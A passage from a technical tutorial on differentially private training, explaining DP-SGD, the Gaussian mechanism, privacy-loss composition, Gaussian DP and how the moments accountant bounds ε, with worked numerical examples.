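# The Gaussian mechanism and the Rényi and moments accountants: tracking privacy loss in deep learning

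## What has to be tracked when a model is trained with differential privacy?

Differentially private training limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one record in its training data. It usually modifies stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a random batch of examples. The private version, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's contribution and adds Gaussian (normally distributed) noise at every step. Adding Gaussian noise to a quantity that one record can change only by a limited amount is called the *Gaussian mechanism*. A training run applies it thousands of times to the same data, and each application loses a little privacy. A *privacy accountant* is the calculation that combines these small losses into a single figure for the whole run.

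*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the moments accountant, which lowered ε, the bound on privacy loss, to single digits for neural networks with up to millions of parameters. In 2017 Ilya Mironov, who co-wrote the paper, defined Rényi differential privacy, a more general notion that includes the same calculation. Newer accountants track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss.

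### How training records leak from a model

A model's parameters depend on its training data, and on some records heavily. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorization as the encoding of particular training sequences in a model's weights, so that the model assigns them very high probability. Anyone who can query such a model can sometimes extract those sequences. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the other 50. According to the review in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early attacks on language models recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, some of them rare and sensitive, and later work found more extraction from larger models and from text repeated in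 the training data. Outsiders have also extracted exact copies from production systems using only query access, as Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*.

A model can complete a stock phrase it never trained on, so a match is not always a leak. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore sets a threshold using comparable text outside the training data, and counts a passage as extracted only if its probability exceeds that threshold. Longer matches are also stronger evidence. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) bases its case for memorization on how unlikely a model is to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance.

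An attacker may want to know only whether someone's record was in the training set, not what the record contains. If a hospital trains a model on its cancer patients, that alone reveals the person's diagnosis. This is called membership inference, and it works on large language models, but not especially well. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to a billion parameters and got scores below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is mildly reassuring, but a better attack could do more. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can do, including those not yet invented.

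### Reading ε and δ

The definition compares two datasets that differ in one record. Call such datasets *adjacent*. A randomized procedure M, for instance a training run, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Since D and D′ can swap places, the limit works in both directions.

Ignoring δ, suppose an output has a 1% probability when a person's record is absent. With the record present, its probability is at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the permitted factor is 22,026, so this bound no longer constrains a 1% event. Similarly, if an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the record was in the data, seeing the output can raise that belief to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10.

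Practitioners nevertheless use values that high. In *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) call ε ≤ 1 strong protection and ε ≤ 10 reasonable for machine-learning models. They admit that a factor of e^10 ≈ 22,026 looks dubious, but defend the threshold partly by arguing that better accounting would show the true guarantees to be tighter than the reported ones.

The term δ is an allowance for rare outputs that break the e^ε limit. To explain how small it should be, Ponomareva and colleagues describe a worst-case procedure that, for each record in the data, has probability δ of producing an output that could only occur if that record were there. With n records, the expected number of people exposed is δn, so δ should be well below 1/n. They suggest δ = 1/n^1.1 as a working rule, though δn is then still about 0.35 for a dataset of 35,000 records, which is not negligible.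 The Gaussian mechanism does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, because for any smaller δ it satisfies the definition with some larger, finite ε.

"Differ in one record" has two common meanings. Under *add-or-remove* adjacency, one dataset has one record more than the other. Under *replace* adjacency, the datasets have the same size, and one record is replaced by an arbitrary other record. Abadi and colleagues use add-or-remove and Pillutla and colleagues use replace, so ε does not mean the same thing in every paper. Separately, a record can be defined as one training example or as everything one user contributed.

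### Privacy loss

The definition puts a limit on a quantity that exists for every single output. Take an output o and compute

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities when the output is continuous. This is the *privacy loss* at o. The output is random, so the privacy loss is a random variable. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, reads it as evidence. A positive value means that D explains the output better than D′ does, a negative value points toward D′, and the magnitude measures how strong the evidence is.

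In an old survey technique, a respondent flips a coin, tells the truth on heads, and on tails flips again and answers "yes" or "no" at random. Someone whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. For the first person, the privacy loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 with probability 3/4 and −ln 3 with probability 1/4. It never exceeds ln 3, so the survey satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3 and δ = 0. Gaussian noise puts no such limit on the privacy loss, because a very large noise value is always possible, so it needs a δ above 0. If the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ for every adjacent pair of datasets, the procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

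### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD needs a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a sampling rate q and a learning rate. For a dataset of N records, a step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch. Each record joins independently with probability q, a scheme known as *Poisson sampling*. Batch sizes vary around an average of qN.
2. For each example in the batch, compute the gradient g, the vector of slopes that shows how the error on that example changes with each parameter. Then clip it: replace g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the vector's Euclidean length. A gradient of length 3C shrinks to a third of its size, and one of length C/2 stays as it is.
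3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by qN, multiply by the learning rate, and subtract the result from the parameters.

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but only after averaging. That would not work here, because one extreme example can still determine almost all of the clipped average. The last step divides by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on who is in the batch. McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018) warn in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* that if the accountant relies on the batch being secret, the exact batch size cannot be released without noise.

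Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for hardware that works best with a fixed size. Most training code instead shuffles the data and takes fixed-size batches in order. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, note that this substitution invalidates a guarantee computed for Poisson sampling.

Clipping limits *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the quantity being released, measured as Euclidean distance. Without clipping, the sensitivity of a neural network's gradient sum has no known limit. With clipping, the sensitivity depends on the kind of adjacency, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) sets out. Adding or removing a record adds or removes one vector of length at most C, so the sum moves by at most C. Replacing a record swaps one such vector for another, which can move the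 sum by up to 2C if the two point in opposite directions. Ponomareva and colleagues give the one-dimensional example of a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, where removing an entry changes the total by at most 1, but changing a −1 to a +1 changes it by 2.

The noise has standard deviation σC under both add-or-remove and replace adjacency, but the sensitivity is twice as large under replace adjacency, so the same training run gets a larger ε. By Steinke's general conversion, an algorithm that is (ε, δ)-private for adding or removing a record is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private for replacing one. An add-or-remove ε of 1 and a replace ε of 2 can therefore describe the same run, so ranking two models by ε requires checking the adjacency used for each.

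### Ten thousand steps

Abadi and colleagues give a useful reference example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 steps and δ = 10^-5, under add-or-remove adjacency. Each record takes part in about 100 steps on average. By the 1/n^1.1 rule, a δ of 10^-5 suits a dataset of roughly 35,000 records, which makes the average batch about 350. The noise on each coordinate of the gradient sum has standard deviation 4C, four times the largest gradient norm that any single record can contribute. Dividing by 350 reduces it to about 0.011C, which is small enough for the model to learn.

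The standard analysis assumes that the attacker sees the noisy update from every step, the starting parameters and the full training recipe, but not the noise or which records are in each batch. Abadi and colleagues also allow the attacker to control every training record except the one being protected. Most people release only the final model, and the guarantee covers that case too, because the final model can be computed from the starting parameters and the noisy updates. The guarantee does not settle whether an attacker who has only the final model learns much less.

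*Composition* means combining the privacy losses of several releases from the same data. Each training step adds fresh noise, so the probability of a whole sequence of updates is a product of one factor per step, each conditional on the updates before it. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the privacy loss of the run is the sum of the privacy losses of its steps. We have to track this total during training.

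The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is *basic composition*. If each step t satisfies (ε_t, δ_t)-differential privacy, the whole run satisfies (Σ_t ε_t, Σ_t δ_t)-differential privacy. When every δ_t is 0, this follows because no step's loss exceeds its ε_t, so the total cannot exceed their sum.

In the running example, one Gaussian release at σ = 4 satisfies (1.18, 10^-7)-differential privacy if the record is certain to be in the batch. Sampling strengthens this guarantee because the record is absent from the batch with probability 1 − q and then has no influence on the step. With probability q it is present and the factor e^ε applies. The average factor is 1 − q + q·e^ε, and Steinke proves accordingly that ε shrinks to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ to qδ. One step then has ε ≈ 0.0223 and δ = 10^-9. Over 10,000 steps, basic composition gives ε ≈ 223 and δ = 10^-5. This guarantee is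 worthless because it allows one person's record to make any output about 10^97 times more probable.

Basic composition adds up the worst-case privacy loss of each release, but the worst cases almost never coincide. Suppose each of 10,000 releases has a privacy loss of either +0.01 or −0.01. The positive value is slightly more probable, by just enough to make each release private with ε = 0.01. Basic composition gives a total of 100, which would occur only if all 10,000 losses were positive. The actual total averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and it exceeds 5 only a few times in a million, so ε = 5 is a valid guarantee at δ = 10^-5. Steinke's companion post, *Composition Basics* (2022), states that for a fixed overall guarantee, the noise on each of k releases has to grow in proportion to k under basic composition, but only in proportion to √k under a theorem that allows a small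 δ. For k = 10,000, these factors are 10,000 and 100, up to constants.

### What an accountant computes

An accountant for DP-SGD computes ε from the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T and δ. It does not use the learning rate, the model's size, the data or the clipping norm. The clipping norm is unnecessary because the noise scales with it and the two cancel. The same program can also search for the smallest σ that meets a target ε.

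McMahan and colleagues recommend keeping the accountant separate from the training code. The training program writes a ledger of every batch draw and every noisy sum, and the accountant processes the ledger afterwards. If someone later proves a tighter bound, a new accountant can process the same ledger without retraining. A tighter bound allows less noise for the same formal guarantee, which McKenna and colleagues describe as "free" utility. They also warn that errors in this area are silent. A mistake that leaves out some of the noise makes the model train better, so the accuracy figures would not reveal the mistake.

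Symbols vary between papers. Steinke writes p for the sampling rate, and McMahan and colleagues write z for the noise multiplier. Here α is the order of a Rényi divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, and λ = α − 1 is the order of the corresponding moment of the privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues use α for the logarithm of that moment, written here as K(λ). All logarithms are natural.

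For the running example, Abadi and colleagues report ε ≈ 9.34 from the strong composition theorem, the best general-purpose result of the time, and ε ≈ 1.26 from the moments accountant. Both values are for the same training run.

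## How much privacy does one Gaussian release give?

The privacy of a single Gaussian release depends only on μ = Δ/σ, the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In DP-SGD the clipping norm cancels, so μ is 1 divided by the noise multiplier under add-or-remove adjacency, and twice that under replace adjacency. The running example has a noise multiplier of 4, so μ = 0.25 per step under add-or-remove adjacency. For now, we assume the record is certain to be in the batch.

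### The privacy loss is itself normal

Take two adjacent datasets whose true values differ by the full Δ, and place those values at 0 (record absent) and Δ (record present). The released output y then comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean Δ, and with standard deviation σ either way. The density at y of a normal distribution with mean m is proportional to exp(−(y − m)²/2σ²), so the logarithm of the ratio is

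L(y) = [y² − (y − Δ)²] / 2σ² = (Δ/σ²)(y − Δ/2).

The y² terms cancel and leave a straight line. An output exactly halfway between 0 and Δ is no evidence either way, and every further unit of y adds the same amount of evidence. If the record is present, y = Δ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and substituting this gives

L = μ²/2 + μZ.

The privacy loss L is therefore normal, with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². At μ = 0.25, the mean is about 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Steinke writes the same distribution with ρ = μ²/2, so its mean is ρ and its variance is 2ρ. If the record is absent, L has mean −μ²/2 and the same variance.

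The number of coordinates in a gradient, often millions, does not itself affect the privacy loss. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until the difference between the two true values lies along one of them. The other coordinates then have the same distribution under both datasets and cancel out of the ratio. Only the Euclidean length of the difference matters, so the accountant's calculation does not require the size of the model.

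### The classical calibration

Usually the question runs the other way: how much noise does a target ε and δ require? Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave a formula in 2006, and Dwork and Aaron Roth tightened it in 2014, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) recount in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*. The 2014 version is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1.

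The formula rests on the sufficient condition that the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. From the normal form above, L > ε exactly when Z > ε/μ − μ/2. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2), so if we ignore the small term μ/2, the condition holds once ε/μ reaches √(2 ln(1/δ)). Rearranging gives the formula with a 1 in place of the 1.25. The slightly larger constant makes up for the neglected μ/2, but only while ε is small.

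For ε = 0.5, δ = 10^-5 and Δ = 1, the formula gives σ = 4.845/0.5 ≈ 9.69.

### The exact formula

*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) replaced the sufficient condition with one that is also necessary.

1. For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value of Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] over all sets S of outputs. This is just the definition of differential privacy, rearranged.
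2. An output y increases that difference if its density under D is more than e^ε times its density under D′, and otherwise does not. The worst set S therefore consists of all outputs with L(y) > ε.
3. If the record is present, the output falls in this set with probability Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the record is absent, the mean of L is −μ²/2 and the probability is Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

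Putting these together gives

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Some adjacent datasets differ by less than Δ. Balle and Wang prove that the expression increases with μ, so the worst case is a pair that differs by exactly Δ. The release therefore satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if δ is at least the expression's value for such a pair. This formula gives the (1.18, 10^-7) guarantee for one unsampled step of the running example.

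The expression has no closed-form solution for σ, so a program has to search for it. Balle and Wang rearrange the expression to avoid numerical trouble where the first argument of Φ changes sign, then use a binary search. Zhao and colleagues derive formulas for slightly larger noise levels that are valid at every ε. The simplest formula uses only logarithms and square roots. In the worked example it gives σ ≈ 9.11, which is only a small improvement.

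The exact answer in the worked example is σ ≈ 7.03. At that noise level the first term of the formula is 2.87 × 10^-4 and the second is 2.77 × 10^-4, and their difference is the required 10^-5. The classical argument drops the second term, so it would put δ at 2.87 × 10^-4, about 29 times too high, and require more noise. Dropping the second term but computing the normal tail exactly would give σ ≈ 8.65. So of the 2.7 reduction in σ from the classical value, about 1.0 comes from computing the tail exactly and about 1.6 from keeping the second term.

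### Where the classical formula goes wrong

The two formulas compare as follows for δ = 10^-5 and Δ = 1.

| ε | Classical σ | Exact σ | Change in noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.45 | 30.75 | −60% |
| 0.5 | 9.69 | 7.03 | −47% |
| 1 | 4.84 | 3.73 | −41% |
| 10 | 0.484 | 0.500 | +6% |

Balle and Wang report saving at least a third of the variance in their experiments. Their detailed results show a slightly smaller saving near ε = 1, where the variance falls by a factor of at least 1.4, or about 29%. This factor is larger when δ is larger, and it grows without limit as ε falls.

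That growth occurs because the classical σ goes to infinity as ε goes to 0, while the required noise does not. A Gaussian release can satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0, and Balle and Wang show that σ = Δ/(2δ) is enough. The tail condition cannot prove this because the privacy loss has a positive mean and so exceeds 0 more than half the time, which means the condition at ε = 0 would require δ to be above one half. Zhao and colleagues work out the exact limit of the required σ, which for δ = 10^-5 is about 39,900 times the sensitivity. That is far too much noise for training a model, but the classical σ is already substantially larger than necessary at ordinary values such as ε = 0.5.

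At large ε the classical formula adds too little noise, which is the more dangerous way to fail. If μ²/2 equals ε, the average privacy loss is ε, so the loss exceeds ε half the time and δ is close to one half. To keep δ small, μ has to stay below √(2ε), so σ must be above Δ/√(2ε). The required noise shrinks like 1/√ε, while the classical σ shrinks like 1/ε and must eventually fall below it. At δ = 10^-5 the classical σ becomes too small at ε = 8.43, according to Zhao and colleagues, and at δ = 10^-4 it becomes too small at ε = 8.00.

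Values of ε around 8 or 10 are common in machine learning, so this is a practical problem. Zhao and colleagues list twelve papers from 2014 to 2018 that used the 2006 or 2014 formula outside its valid range and so did not have the guarantee they reported. Many of the noise shortfalls were small. One paper used ε = 10 and δ = 10^-5 (the last row of the table), where the noise was 3% too low and the true ε was about 10.4.

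### μ as a guarantee in its own right

Since μ determines δ for every ε, it can serve as the privacy guarantee. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define a procedure as *μ-Gaussian differentially private* if using its output to distinguish any two adjacent datasets is at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, with variance 1 in both cases. An attacker who wrongly flags a fraction a of absent records as present must then miss at least a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ) of the present ones. The smallest μ for which the Gaussian mechanism meets this definition is Δ/σ.

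An attacker who wrongly flags 5% of absent records can correctly flag at most 8% of present ones at μ = 0.25, 26% at μ = 1 and 91% at μ = 3. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically no privacy. Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculate in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* that, at δ = 10^-5, μ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.34, μ = 0.5 to ε = 2, μ = 1 to ε = 4.4 and μ = 2 to ε = 10. For people used to choosing ε with δ = 0, they suggest a cautious rule of setting μ to one fifth of the ε those people would have accepted.

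A single (ε, δ) pair carries less information than μ, and two values of μ can always be compared directly. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10^-9 can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^-5, though most readers would guess the opposite.

### Adding up releases without sampling

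When T Gaussian answers are computed from the same data, each with the same μ, their privacy losses add. In the worst case, each loss is normal with mean μ²/2 and variance μ² regardless of the earlier answers, and the fresh noise makes the losses independent. Their sum is therefore normal with mean Tμ²/2 and variance Tμ², which is exactly the distribution of the privacy loss for one release with μ√T in place of μ.

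Geometrically, the T answers form one vector. If the record shifts each answer by Δ, then by the Pythagorean theorem it shifts the vector by √T·Δ. The noise in each coordinate still has standard deviation σ.

When the releases have different noise levels, the total is √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²). Dong and colleagues prove that this also holds when each question depends on earlier answers, as in training, where every gradient depends on the current parameters. No smaller total is valid for every such sequence, as *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) also notes.

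If every record were in every batch, the 10,000 steps of the running example would have μ = 0.25 × 100 = 25. The privacy loss would average 312.5 with a standard deviation of 25, and ε at δ = 10^-5 would be about 418. Basic composition of the (1.18, 10^-7) guarantees would give ε = 11,800 with δ = 10^-3. The first calculation is exact, so tighter accounting could not lower its ε, but 418 is too large to be a useful guarantee.

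To bring the full-batch run down to ε = 1, the noise multiplier would have to be 3.73 × 100 = 373. Each sum would contain all 35,000 clipped gradients instead of about 350, so the noise on the average gradient would still be about 0.011C per coordinate, the same as in the sampled run at σ = 4. However, every step would process 100 times as many examples.

### What random batches change

With Poisson sampling, the attacker sees the noisy sum but does not know whether the record was in the batch. Set C = 1 and suppose that all the other gradients are zero, which gives the attacker the clearest view. If the record is not in the dataset, the output is normal with mean 0. If it is in the dataset, the output has mean 1 with probability q and mean 0 with probability 1 − q. Its density is a weighted average of two normal densities, a *mixture*:

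(1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²).

Dividing by the density without the record and taking the logarithm gives

L_sampled = ln(1 − q + q·e^ℓ),

where ℓ is the privacy loss that the same output would have had without sampling. Dong and colleagues use this expression in their analysis of DP-SGD. The unsampled loss ℓ is a straight line in the output, which is why it is normal. The sampled loss is a curve.

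In the running example, an output four standard deviations above zero has ℓ ≈ 0.97, which sampling reduces to 0.016. An output four standard deviations below zero has ℓ ≈ −1.03, which becomes −0.0065. Sampling is meant to shrink the losses, but it also makes them lopsided. The loss has no upper limit, but it never falls below ln(1 − q) ≈ −0.01 however low the output is, because the record might not have been in the batch.

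Sampling also makes the distribution of the privacy loss depend on whether the record is added or removed. The loss is bounded below in one case and above in the other, so an accountant has to check both. No single μ describes a sampled step exactly, and the square-root rule cannot be applied to it directly. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) also notes this limit for the subsampled Gaussian mechanism.

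As Balle and Wang described it in 2018, one could either calibrate each release exactly and then combine the resulting (ε, δ) pairs with a looser theorem, or combine the releases tightly through Rényi divergence and lose the exact calibration. Numerical accountants have since made it possible to avoid this choice. The sum of thousands of small sampled losses also tends to be close to normal, by the central limit theorem, so a single μ can describe a whole run well even though it cannot describe one step. Gomez and colleagues checked this on an image-classification run with σ = 9.4, q = 0.33 and 2,000 steps, using a numerical accountant to obtain μ. Shifting the attacker's two error rates by 0.1 percentage points covered the gap between the exact curve and the best valid μ, compared with 21.7 points for a single (ε, δ) pair.

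## How does the moments accountant add up thousands of steps?

Before the moments accountant, the best general way to bound ε for a DP-SGD run combined three theorems: one for the noise, one for the random batches and one for the number of steps. Only an (ε, δ) pair passes from each theorem to the next, and it contains very little information about the underlying privacy loss. As a result, this method gives a bound of 9.34 on ε in the running example, while the moments accountant gives 1.26.

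### The older route

For one step in which the record is certain to be in the batch, the classical Gaussian formula gives ε₀ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ₀))/σ for whatever δ₀ we choose. At σ = 4 and δ₀ = 5 × 10^-8, ε₀ is 1.46. This is outside the formula's valid range, but it is still a safe upper bound here because the exact value is 1.22.

Choosing batches at random strengthens the guarantee, an effect called *amplification by sampling*. Abadi and colleagues use the common approximation that a step with guarantee (ε₀, δ₀) for the records in the batch has guarantee (qε₀, qδ₀) for the whole dataset, which here is (0.0146, 5 × 10^-10).

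Privacy amplification depends on more than each record having probability q of being used. Steinke describes a scheme that processes the entire dataset with probability q and nothing otherwise. Each record is used with probability q, but there is no meaningful amplification because the output usually reveals whether the data was processed. Poisson sampling avoids this by including each record independently of the others.

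The last theorem is *strong composition*, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010. If each of T steps satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-differential privacy, the whole run satisfies it with δ = Tδ₁ + δ* and

ε = ε₁ · √(2T ln(1/δ*)) + T · ε₁ · (e^ε₁ − 1),

where δ* is an extra allowance that we choose. The first term covers random fluctuations in the total loss, which grow like √T. The second covers its average, which grows like T. With δ* = 5 × 10^-6 the terms are 7.21 and 2.14, and ε is 9.35, almost exactly the published 9.34.

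That figure is too low for the old method, because the approximation qε₀ is accurate only when ε₀ is small. For ε₀ = 1.46, the exact amplification formula, ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)), gives 0.032 instead of 0.0146. Starting from the exact Gaussian value of 1.22, it gives 0.023. With that value, strong composition gives an ε of about 17, or about 14 with a sharper version of the theorem that Steinke proves. The published comparison therefore seems to understate the moments accountant's improvement.

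### What an (ε, δ) pair throws away

After amplification, we know only that a step's privacy loss stays below about 0.023 except with a tiny probability. Strong composition must cover the worst procedure that fits this description, one whose loss is always close to +0.023 or −0.023. The loss of a sampled Gaussian step is usually much smaller. Its standard deviation is about q√(e^(1/σ²) − 1), which is 0.0025 in the running example, about a ninth of the worst-case standard deviation.

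Steinke describes the same waste as bounding the tail twice. Converting the Gaussian loss into an (ε₀, δ₀) pair adds a factor of about √(ln(1/δ₀)), and strong composition adds a similar factor when it bounds the tail of the sum. Only the tail of the total matters, so bounding it once should be enough.

### The log-moment

The moments accountant tracks a different summary of the privacy loss L. For a positive number λ, define

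K(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)],

where E is the average over the random output. The accountant takes the largest value of this quantity over all adjacent datasets and, for a training run, over everything that earlier steps could have released.

The exponential gives large losses more weight than small ones, and a larger λ increases the difference. At λ = 19, a loss of 0.5 gets about 13,000 times the weight of a loss of zero. For a Gaussian release without sampling, whose privacy loss is normally distributed, K(λ) = λ(λ + 1)μ²/2.

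If we know K for every λ, this stage loses no information. *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2018) points out that two random variables with the same K have the same distribution. The accountant loses accuracy later, when it converts K into ε and δ.

Researchers already knew that tracking moments gave better results for plain Gaussian releases. Abadi and colleagues showed that it also works with random batches.

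### Why log-moments add

The privacy losses of two training steps are not independent, because the gradients in step 2 depend on the parameters that step 1 produced. The proof has to account for this dependence.

1. The total loss is L₁ + L₂, so e^(λL) is the product of e^(λL₁) and e^(λL₂).
2. Fix the output of step 1. The only randomness left is the fresh batch and fresh noise of step 2. The average of e^(λL₂) is then at most e^(K₂(λ)), because K₂ is already the largest value over all possible earlier outputs.
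3. This limit is the same whatever step 1 released, so it can come outside the average over step 1. That leaves E[e^(λL₁)] · e^(K₂(λ)), which is at most e^(K₁(λ) + K₂(λ)).

Taking logarithms gives K(λ) ≤ K₁(λ) + K₂(λ), and repeating the argument extends this bound to any number of steps. For T identical steps, the total is at most T times the value for one step. If the noise or sampling rate changes during training, the accountant adds the values for the individual steps instead.

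Strong composition has a similar proof. Steinke shows that a step with δ = 0 has K(λ) ≤ ½ε²λ(λ + 1), adds these bounds over the steps, and converts the sum at the end. Abadi and colleagues note that applying their method to steps known only by their ε roughly reproduces the strong composition theorem. Their accountant's improvement therefore comes from computing K directly from the Gaussian noise and the sampling, not from adding moments. In the running example, bounding K using only ε₁ = 0.023 gives a coefficient of λ(λ + 1) about 80 times the true one.

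### One tail bound at the end

To get back to ε and δ, the accountant uses Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative: the probability that it reaches a times its average is at most 1/a. Apply this to e^(λL). The loss L is at least ε exactly when e^(λL) is at least e^(λε), so

Pr[L ≥ ε] ≤ E[e^(λL)] / e^(λε) = e^(K(λ) − λε).

A procedure whose loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, so the right-hand side is a valid δ. This is true for every λ, and we can keep the best one:

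δ = min over λ of e^(K(λ) − λε).

If δ is fixed and we want ε, rearranging gives

ε = min over λ of (K(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The accountant takes the minimum only after adding up the steps, so it applies the tail bound just once for the whole run. That bound comes from Markov's inequality, which is loose, and a tighter conversion now exists. The code of Abadi and colleagues can convert the running total into a privacy guarantee after any step, and the training loop stops once the privacy budget runs out.

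### The two integrals

What remains is to find K(λ) for a single step. The worst case is the one from the previous section. Without the record, the output has the normal density p₀, with mean 0. With it, the density is the mixture m = (1 − q)p₀ + q·p₁, where p₁ is the same normal density shifted to mean 1. Both directions count, so there are two averages to compute:

E₁ = ∫ p₀(z) · (p₀(z)/m(z))^λ dz,

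E₂ = ∫ m(z) · (m(z)/p₀(z))^λ dz.

K(λ) is the logarithm of the larger of the two integrals. Abadi and colleagues evaluated both numerically and found that values of λ up to 32 were enough for the settings they considered. With whole-number values of λ, the accountant keeps 32 running totals and adds to each of them at every step. To find ε, it computes a value from each total and takes the smallest.

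### Reproducing 1.26 by hand

The integral E₂ is the larger of the two in the running example, and a short expansion approximates it well. Write r for the ratio p₁/p₀. Then m/p₀ = 1 + q(r − 1), and moving one factor of m/p₀ into the power turns E₂ into the average of (1 + q(r − 1))^(λ+1) when z follows p₀. Expand the power:

- The constant term is 1.
- The term in q is (λ + 1)q times the average of r − 1, which is zero because p₁ and p₀ both integrate to 1.
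- The term in q² is ½λ(λ + 1)q² times the average of (r − 1)², which works out to e^(1/σ²) − 1.

Since ln(1 + x) ≈ x for small x, one step costs

K(λ) ≈ ½q²λ(λ + 1)(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

Because the linear term in q vanishes, the privacy loss of each step scales with the square of the sampling rate q. Halving q quarters the loss per step, so doubling the number of steps to keep the same number of passes over the data still halves the total.

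In the running example e^(1/16) − 1 = 0.0645, so one step costs 3.22 × 10^-6 · λ(λ + 1) and 10,000 steps cost 0.0322 · λ(λ + 1). With ln(1/δ) = 11.51, the bound to minimize is

ε ≈ 0.0322(λ + 1) + 11.51/λ.

| λ | Cost of the steps | Cost of the tail | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.193 | 2.303 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.355 | 1.151 | 1.51 |
| 19 | 0.645 | 0.606 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 1.064 | 0.360 | 1.42 |

The first term rises with λ and the second falls. Their sum is smallest near λ = √(11.51/0.0322) ≈ 18.9, where ε is 1.251. The q³ term adds 0.008, which brings ε to 1.259, or about 1.26. A later exact formula for whole-number λ includes all the remaining terms, but they barely change ε here.

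The balance also implies that four times as many steps should roughly double ε. After 400 epochs (passes over the data) instead of 100, the published value is 2.55, and the formula above gives 2.57. Under strong composition, ε more than doubles over the same period, from 9.34 to 24.22, because the bound's second term grows in proportion to T.

### Why the published formula gives a worse answer

Abadi and colleagues also give a closed-form bound for one step,

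K(λ) ≤ q²λ(λ + 1) / ((1 − q)σ²) + O(q³λ³/σ³),

where the O term stands for a remainder of that order with an unspecified constant. A reader who puts the running example into the leading part gets ε ≈ 1.77, not 1.26.

The formula overestimates ε because its proof rounds ½(e^(1/σ²) − 1) up to 1/σ². At σ = 1 this makes little difference, replacing 0.86 with 1. At σ = 4 it replaces 0.032 with 0.0625, almost doubling the bound on each step's privacy loss. The best λ falls to about 13.5, and ε rises by a factor of about √2 because it grows roughly with the square root of the per-step bound. The formula also contains an unspecified constant, which is another reason not to use it as an accountant. It was meant to prove how ε scales, and the reported values came from the numerical integrals.

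The bound also requires σ ≥ 1, q below 1/(16σ), and λ no greater than σ² ln(1/(qσ)). In the running example, q has to be below 0.0156 and λ cannot exceed 51, and both conditions hold. The limit on λ is needed because K grows much faster than the formula predicts at very large λ, where the average depends mostly on the rare event that the record was in the batch and the noise also pointed strongly toward it.

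### The scaling theorem

The closed-form bound leads to the main theorem of Abadi and colleagues. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for any ε below c₁q²T and any δ above 0, DP-SGD satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

σ ≥ c₂ · q · √(T ln(1/δ)) / ε.

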